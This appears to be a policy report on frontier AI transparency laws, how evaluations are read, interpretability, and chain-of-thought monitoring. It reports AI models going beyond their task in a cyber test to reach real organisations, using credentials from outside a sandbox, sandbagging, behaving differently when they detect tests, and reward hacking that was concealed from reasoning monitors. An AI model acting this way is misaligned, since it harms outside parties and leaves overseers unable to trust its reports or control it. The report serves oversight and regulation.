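The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI start-ups and has campaigned against rules on how companies develop models. When Newsom signed SB 53, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged that the act made some allowance for start-ups but warned that it could still squeeze them out and entrench the largest companies. The economic reasoning is sound, because preparing a report costs much the same whatever the company's size. A $2 million compliance bill is 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 10% for one earning $20 million. Large developers may even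 welcome such rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed Illinois's bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

The objection is weak against SB 53, though. Most start-ups build on other companies' models and never come near 10^26 operations. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A company that can afford this but earns less than $500 million a year doesn't have to publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments. Its transparency report can be a single page containing seven basic facts. It must also report critical safety incidents and follow the rules that protect whistleblowers. Legislators had raised the revenue threshold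 from $100 million in response to opponents.

The objection applies more strongly to what may come next. Cheaper chips will bring smaller companies over a fixed threshold. The Reason Foundation warns that compliance will become steadily harder if five or ten more states write their own definitions, which would hurt companies without large legal departments most. California's government has also proposed baseline standards for "all AI companies", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If legislators took that phrase literally, they would abandon the distinction that keeps the current burden light.

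### The safety framework

Under SB 53 a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them
- applying safeguards according to the results
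- reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
- protecting unreleased weights from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff carry out all of this
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around its overseers

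A good framework lets a reader see what the developer considers dangerous and what it has promised to do about it. The reader can also hold the developer to those promises later, because a developer that breaks its own framework violates the act. The developer may weaken its promises, but if it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The developer decides how much to promise. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The law requires developers to set thresholds, at whatever level they choose, and to describe how they use outside testers, if they use any. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer vague wording. Suppose one developer writes that independent biologists will test every new model for ten working days before release, and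 another writes that it consults external experts where appropriate. If both release a model after eight days of outside testing, the first has broken its framework and risks a penalty, while the second has almost certainly complied.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a fair reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a weaker one for letting companies set every threshold, since an agency could set minimum standards and revise them as testing improves. Governor Newsom's administration now recommends that California set the baseline.

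A developer can also lawfully leave many kinds of harm out of its framework. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides, one at a time, or a hiring tool that discriminated against a million applicants would fall outside this definition, so the framework would not have to mention either.

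### The transparency report

The transparency report covers a particular model, while the framework covers the company's general approach. Under SB 53, a developer must publish the report no later than the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of one. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

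The invented developer whose model helped with 30 of 1,000 requests about growing a virus would have to summarise the assessment and its result in its report, provided that it ran the test under its framework. But SB 53 does not explicitly require it to disclose the figure of 30, the number of attempts, the wording of the requests or whether the filters were on. The developer could write that the model refused the great majority of dangerous requests and that, with its safeguards, the remaining risk was acceptable. A regulator might call that a misleading statement, which the act prohibits, but the company could defend it as a good-faith summary. A drafter who wants the 3% figure should ask for the numbers of attempts and successes and the conditions of the test.

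The developer may also redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions where it safely can. It can publish the report on the day it releases the model, which leaves nobody outside the company time to object before the public starts using the model.

### How the four sets of rules compare

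MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions and requirements of the three state laws as nearly identical. The main exception is Illinois's independent audit. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, is voluntary. Developers sign it as one way to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act. The table compares the code's safety and security chapter with the state laws.

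| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25, or designated by the Commission |
| Revenue line for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published, from 2028 | Full version to the AI Office; public summary where needed |
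| Report on each model | Published; large developers add risk summaries | Much as in California | Much as in California, with machine-readable risk summaries | Detailed report to the AI Office; public summary where needed |
| Internal deployment | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Confidential summary every three months | Much as in California | Model report describes use in developing, overseeing and evaluating models |
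| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual independent audit | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |

The American laws make more documents public than the EU does, but the EU's regulator gets more detail. Under the Code, a developer must explain to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples help a specialist judge the quality of a test, but five can easily miss rare results. In the virus example, where 3% of attempts succeeded, five random samples would have only about a 14% chance (1 − 0.97^5) of including a success. A regulator worried about rare failures should ask for samples of those failures.

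### Models that developers use before release

A developer may use its best model internally for months before release, and a transparency report comes too late for anything that happens in that time. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do "privileged" work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the systems that run them. It includes models that the public can also use, since a released model may have far more access and freedom inside the company than a customer would give it. A misaligned or compromised model doing this work could insert weaknesses into code, distort safety research or corrupt its successor's training data.

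SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The public cannot obtain the summary through a records request. The act sets almost no requirements for the summary's contents, so a developer could lawfully write two paragraphs concluding that the risk is low, without explaining which tasks the model performs or who checks its work. A company that made no assessment in the period would have nothing to summarise, although its framework must describe how it assesses such risks.

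Charnock and colleagues propose specific questions to fill this gap, in four categories. They also consider what a developer might lose by answering.

| Category | What the developer would disclose | Main risks of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; their share of the computation for running models internally | Reveals research strategy; may push competitors to automate faster |
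| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Reveals methods; attracts criticism |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring | Helps attackers, or a misaligned model, avoid detection |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; who has access; how it responds to worrying behaviour | Damages reputation; may discourage the company from looking for problems |

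Their main remedy is to publish a general account and give the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted evaluators. For example, a developer could tell the public that it monitors its coding agents and tell the regulator how the monitor works. It could also delay publishing facts that would reveal an unreleased model. These measures should protect most trade secrets. They can't protect a company from a regulator who reads the report and finds its practices inadequate, but exposing inadequate practices is a reason to require the report. The worry about discouraging self-examination is more serious, because a company that must disclose every internal test may run fewer. A drafter could reduce the incentive to skip tests by making certain ones mandatory.

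Some of the information is less sensitive than companies might claim. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of its AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computation. Charnock and colleagues expected developers to guard information about computation, among other subjects. But Anthropic chose what to measure and how, so its figures would be hard to compare with another company's unless a regulator set the definitions.

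For a shorter form, Charnock and colleagues would keep four questions: which worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models, what safety measures it applies, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews and how. They recommend a report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The fixed deadline is easier to enforce. Requiring a report after a significant change means a sudden jump in capability can be reported sooner, but the company itself decides whether the jump was significant. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead because their reports create a written record. That may be too optimistic, since a record discourages misleading reports only if someone can later discover what really happened.

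The question about human review would be the most useful one to add to California's summary. The developer can answer it by keeping records, without understanding how its models work, and the answer reveals little about its methods. If human experts reviewed 90% of the changes in March and 40% in September, the Office of Emergency Services could see that people were checking less of the work and ask why.

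## Reading test results: what evaluations show and miss

The risk summaries that large developers publish depend heavily on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Two developers can test for the same danger and honestly report very different scores, because the scores depend on choices the testers made beforehand.

### How testers build an evaluation

Testers start by turning a worry into a task with a result they can check. To test hacking ability, they often use a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must retrieve protected data, the "flag", from a computer system. They then choose the model version, tools, time limit, number of attempts, safeguards and scoring method.

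The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, set Claude Mythos 5 a challenge of this kind in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the flag was in a simulated network, the model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. AISI ran the test 43 times, and in nine runs the model went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations. A tester who ran the challenge once would have had about a four in five chance of seeing nothing wrong.

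A reader needs seven details to interpret a score.

| Detail | Why the score depends on it |
|---|---|
| Task | A model may manage one step of an attack but not the whole |
| Model version | Later training can add or remove an ability |
| Tools and limits | A model with internet access and a day to work can do more than one with ten minutes and no tools |
| Attempts | A 3% chance of success per attempt becomes 95% over 100 independent attempts |
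| Safeguards | Filters and refusals can hide what the model is able to do |
| Scoring | A lenient grader and a strict one can score the same answer differently |
| Threshold | Unless the developer fixed one beforehand, it can call almost any score acceptable |

The developer or its testers know all seven, so a law can simply require their disclosure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives most of this information in its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. It names the tasks, says it had ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible, and explains that it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

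A difference between two scores is weaker evidence when it comes from fewer attempts. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier one in 3 of 10. If the two were equally able, and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a gap at least that wide would still appear about 37% of the time. On AISI's expert hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference the institute called within the margin of error, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

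Tests run with a model's safeguards off show what it could do for someone who had got past them, while tests with them on show what an ordinary user could get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes agent tests without the extra safeguards that customers encounter, and a test of covert influence campaigns on a variant with reduced safety training, so neither result describes the public product. OpenAI tested its models' own refusals using cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but the average refusal rate understates the danger from a persistent attacker, who can keep trying new prompts until one works.

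Scoring is easy when a computer can check for a flag and much harder when the output is a plan. In its biology trial of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked graders to judge work that teams had produced with the model's help. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But they have never given a team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but objected that Anthropic had not specified what score would have reached the threshold. This omission is serious because outsiders can't tell whether a 4 next time would change the decision.

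### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model breaks into a network during a test, it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it a poor prompt, too little time or a broken tool. It may even have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and testers who do it badly will underestimate the model.

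In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. Unlike some earlier networks, it had no weak route planted by its designers. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, reviewed the design.

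GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs it completed, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. A twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every run.

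The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use, because the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start through extra access.

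Under those conditions, GPT-6.2 Astra could reliably compromise a well-built network. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts. AISI would have to repeat the test without the extra access to find out how much that access helped. The error is also a reason to require developers and testers to report known faults, since a fault in a test can change what a success shows.

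GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are more informative than most because two other models solved the same network, so the task was possible. The failures do not prove that the older model is harmless. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, the security company that ran the tests, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges in a different set based on real systems, while GPT-6 Astra solved 86. A regulator who saw only the Zero Energy result might have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not hack at all.

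Test results showing that models fail at a task can also go out of date quickly. Until April 2026, no model had completed The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended network. By November, two models could defeat Zero Energy, which simulates a hardened network. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten for much longer.

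Careful evaluators word their conclusions to allow for this asymmetry. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help or, given a general goal, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" that level, without waiting for proof. AISI later found that its results supported the rating for both Astra models. METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but was less certain about what the model could not do. It thought full automation of AI research and development unlikely.

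### Clean results and rare failures

Tests of behaviour raise a similar problem, because a model that never misbehaves in a test may still misbehave occasionally in use. Suppose a developer runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

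After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. Over ten million uses, that rate would produce 30,000 failures. The real number could be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000.

The developer would need about three million trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that failures occur in fewer than one in a million uses. That may be affordable for short questions but not for long tasks. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, three million runs of Zero Energy would cost about $500 million. Small tests leave more doubt, since a model that failed all 12 runs might still have a 22% chance of succeeding on the next.

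The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the developer wrote 20 scenarios and ran each 50 times, it could truthfully report 1,000 trials. But if the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, those trials provide little more information than 20 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 14%.

Real use can also be more demanding than the test. Users make requests the company didn't anticipate and connect the model to tools the testers never tried, and some deliberately search for prompts that get past its safeguards. Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. If a model has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step, it has about a 39% chance of taking at least one over 500 steps.

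When a developer reports a very low rate, a regulator should ask which trials it counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four, but no others as severe.

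Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. The second rate is closer to what a regulator needs because Anthropic chose the 141,000 transcripts as ones in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Over 98% of the larger set showed no sign of internet access. Incidents of this kind also led Anthropic to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) as "low" rather than "very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

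### Models that recognise the test

Even a large and varied set of trials may mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

Anthropic's own figure is lower because it measured something narrower. An investigator used interpretability tools to examine each transcript from the company's automated behaviour tests, and a judge model then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tested model had internally treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a concrete choice. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts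 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. OpenAI also found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

These findings make good results harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. The model may have become more restrained, or better at recognising tests. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's greater suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports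 that Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of their training or because they recognised tests.

One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice began the prompt by explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It used one environment, so it does not show how much the model's behaviour changes in others.

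Some simple arithmetic shows why the share of runs in which a model recognises a test is not enough. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs and misbehaves in 1% of those, but misbehaves in 10% of runs where it suspects nothing. The developer will measure

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%

If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary work, customers will see a misbehaviour rate close to 10%. If suspecting a test did not change its behaviour, the measured rate would be accurate, even if the model still suspected a test 96% of the time. A regulator therefore needs to know how often the model suspects a test, and how often it misbehaves when it does and when it doesn't. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's awareness affects its behaviour.

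A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the AISI incident by recreating the original test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. This is sensible because a model that can mistake real people for simulated ones may make the same mistake outside a test. Developers should not be able to dismiss a bad result by saying the model thought it was being tested.

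Researchers have proposed several ways to make good results more trustworthy. The simplest is to run the same test with and without hints that it is a test, as peralice did, and publish both rates. Researchers with access to the model's internal workings can also try to suppress its recognition of the test and see whether its behaviour changes. Another approach is to build tests from real work, as OpenAI did when it assessed GPT-6 Astra in a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Such tests should be harder to recognise, although models may learn to spot them. After release, a developer can sample real use, subject to its users' privacy, where there is no test to recognise.

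Making tests more realistic can also make them dangerous. AISI had given models internet access to match a real attacker's tools, which let Mythos 5 reach real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests in real time. Most testing had resumed by October. A rule that requires realistic tests should therefore also require safeguards for people outside the tests.

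### Test questions in the training data

A model can do well on a test because it has already seen the questions. Researchers often publish their tests, people discuss the answers online, and developers then collect those pages as training data. Suppose 60 of a test's 200 questions were in the training data, along with their answers. If the model gets all 60 right and half of the other 140, it will score 65%, although it scores only 50% on the questions it hasn't seen.

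In a test of dangerous knowledge, this error makes the model look more capable than it is, which may cause needless alarm, but in a test of refusals it makes the model look safer than it is. A model trained to decline 1,000 particular requests may decline all of them and still help someone who asks in a new way. Developers have good reason to reuse old attacks, since they need to check that past weaknesses have not returned. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra and also ran new automated attacks. A report should give separate results for old and new attacks, because a combined score could hide a poor result on the new ones.

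A fresh version of a test can show that an old score is misleading, though it may not show why. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Leaked answers could explain some of that difference, but the newer flaws may have been harder to exploit. The original test was also no longer useful for comparing strong models, since no model can score above 100%.

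To find out whether answers leaked, someone has to search the training data for the test questions. This is the same membership query the novelist needed to find her book, and secrecy and paraphrases make it difficult here too. Testers therefore often keep a set of questions private or write new ones after the training data's cut-off date. They can also put a canary string, a unique piece of random text, in every test file. Developers can then find and remove those files before training, and if a finished model can reproduce the string, that is a strong sign that its training data included the test. A law that required developers to publish every question would soon ruin the tests, because private questions work only while they stay private. Regulators should see the questions in confidence, while the public gets a description of the test and perhaps a few examples.

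### Claims a regulator can rely on

Developers will often summarize all of this in a sentence or two of a transparency report, and some of those sentences deserve much more trust than others.

| Claim | How far a regulator can rely on it |
|---|---|
| The model did this in a test | A long way, if testers kept the logs and ruled out cheating and setup errors |
| The new model is more capable than the old one | A long way, if the conditions were the same and the gap is wide |
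| The safeguards stopped this share of attacks | For those attacks only; expect a worse result on new ones |
| The model cannot do this | Not far, and for months rather than years |
| The model fails in fewer than one in 1,000 uses | Not far, without enough independent trials and evidence from real use |
| The model behaves as intended | Least of all, if it recognises tests and nobody has measured the effect |

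A regulator can require precautions as soon as a developer reports that a model succeeded at a dangerous task. A reported failure should carry less weight, and should count at all only if the developer explains how hard its testers tried, what tools they used and how long they spent. Reported failures should also expire. A developer that relied in December 2026 on an April finding that models could not break into a hardened network would have been badly wrong, so a rule might require new tests every six months and whenever the model gains significant new tools.

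Regulators should also ask in advance what score would count as reaching a threshold. In the biology trial, Anthropic could have committed before testing to treat a feasibility score of, say, 5 out of 10 as reaching its second threshold. SB 53 lets developers choose their thresholds, so a reporting law could require them to tie each one to a test score and file that score with the regulator before testing begins, so that they could not change it after seeing the result.

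## What developers cannot report because they do not know it

A developer can file a threshold before testing because it knows what the test will measure. If a law also required developers to explain how their models reach their answers, they could comply only as far as they understood the models.

Suppose a bank uses a large language model to assess loan applications, and the model recommends refusing a woman who earns €30,000 a year. The bank's and developer's logs record the model's version, its standing instructions, the text of her application and the answer. The developer also has the training code, data records and weights. With the same input, settings and hardware, it can usually rerun the calculation, get the same recommendation and save every number the network computes.

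But those numbers don't explain the refusal, and they give little help in predicting how the model will treat an unusual applicant, such as someone who earns half her salary in a foreign currency. A company can hand over code, data records, weights and logs as soon as a law requires it, but explaining the model's decisions takes research that may fail.

### How researchers look inside a model

At each layer of the network, the model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, known as activations. One concept is usually spread across many of these numbers, and one number usually plays a part in many concepts. Interpretability researchers therefore often train a second, simpler network to rewrite each list as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

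a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here a is the list of activations, each d is a fixed pattern, or "feature", and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes most of the f values to zero, so only a small fraction of the features are active at once. The researchers then collect the texts that activate a feature most. If nearly all of these texts involve someone planning harm, they might label the feature "harm detection". The label is a guess that they still have to test.

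Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used features like these to study an odd behavior in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The model correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions they gave it. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, it got only 48.1% right, about the rate expected from guessing.

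Goel and colleagues traced the features through attention to see how this happened. Attention sets how much the model draws on each earlier token. The model multiplies a "query" from its current position by a "key" from each earlier position, then converts the scores into shares of attention. In an invented example, the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one 0, so the right answer gets e²/(e² + 1), or 88% of the attention. If its score falls by 3, its share drops to 27%. They found that a refusal feature in the query combined with harm-detection features in the keys to lower the correct answer's score in this way, so the parts of the network that normally pick it out no longer attended to it.

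They tested this plausible explanation by altering the model. When they suppressed the single refusal feature while the model worked, accuracy rose to 93%. Suppressing the feature should have changed little if it had only accompanied the wrong answers and not helped cause them. A regulator who wants a true explanation should ask for this kind of evidence. But the result covers one habit of one old model, on questions chosen because they made the habit easy to measure, and about nine of the 129 answers were still wrong. Anthropic's team asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

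### How much researchers can explain

Researchers can now sometimes read the steps a model takes but does not write out. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model may represent "Texas" internally before it answers "Austin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for finding such steps, called the J++ lens, which measures how small changes in a middle layer would affect the model's later output. It finds the steps more reliably than earlier versions, partly because it discards noisy data and filters out spurious words. Two companies could therefore get different readings from the same model by using different lenses, so a report would have to name the tool.

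Some researchers think networks are less tangled than most of their colleagues have assumed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that individual neurons, long considered too complex to study directly, can be described concisely and behave predictably. Their employer, the interpretability company Goodfire, would gain if they are right. Even with a good description of each neuron, explaining the bank's refusal would take much more work, because it depends on many neurons acting together.

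Interpretability teams at two leading laboratories have adopted more modest goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had previously aimed to understand networks fully. Lindsey gives urgent safety work as the main reason and does not concede that full understanding is impossible. Still, neither team now focuses on the complete account that a general duty to explain would require.

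Their published results also show that explanations are patchy. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues said their method of tracing features gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises a more basic difficulty. Méloux and colleagues studied small networks that computed simple logical functions, and found that several incompatible explanations could meet the usual standards equally well. If that is true of frontier models too, a company ordered to explain its model could choose the most flattering explanation.

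A narrower duty is more realistic. A law could require a developer to investigate the cause of a serious failure with the best available tools, and to report what it altered and how much the behaviour changed. "We did not find the cause" would have to be a lawful answer.

### What a model writes before it answers

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they give a final answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. In the loan case, it might include a statement that the applicant's debts are high for her income, which looks like the explanation she wants.

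A model's reasoning text is valuable evidence because the model often needs it as working memory on hard problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that could read the reasoning did far better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned longer were also easier to monitor. According to AISI, developers typically have one frontier model review another's actions and reasoning text.

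But a model's reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put hints about the answer in test questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only about a quarter of the time. If the loan applicant's postcode had influenced the bank's model, its reasoning might likewise mention only her debts.

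*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety, and reports on newer models support the concern that it is fragile. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thought Astra could apparently solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head".

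In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models reason without written steps and how well they control what they write in their reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text after the first stage of training, and models with certain designs, reasoned better without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could give models more control over what they wrote. The team calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. A regulator who relies on models' written reasoning today should therefore expect it to become less informative.

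### Google's accidental penalty

Developers can also damage this evidence by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", earns a good score without doing the task properly, as when a model edits the test that checks its code instead of fixing the code.

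Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run in which a penalty could affect the model's reasoning. During training, hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, and the share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The experiment was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger runs.

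The 61% figure is based on word counts, while the 11.2% and 36.4% figures are shares of hacks. If the model carried out 1,000 hacks in an early stretch of training, the 26% increase would mean 1,260 in a late stretch of the same length, and silent hacks would rise from 112 to about 459. Someone who judged the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a great improvement while silent hacks quadrupled. Google could see the problem because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning.

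OpenAI made a similar mistake, investigated it, and concluded that the training was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The damage seems to vary, so a developer has to measure it each time.

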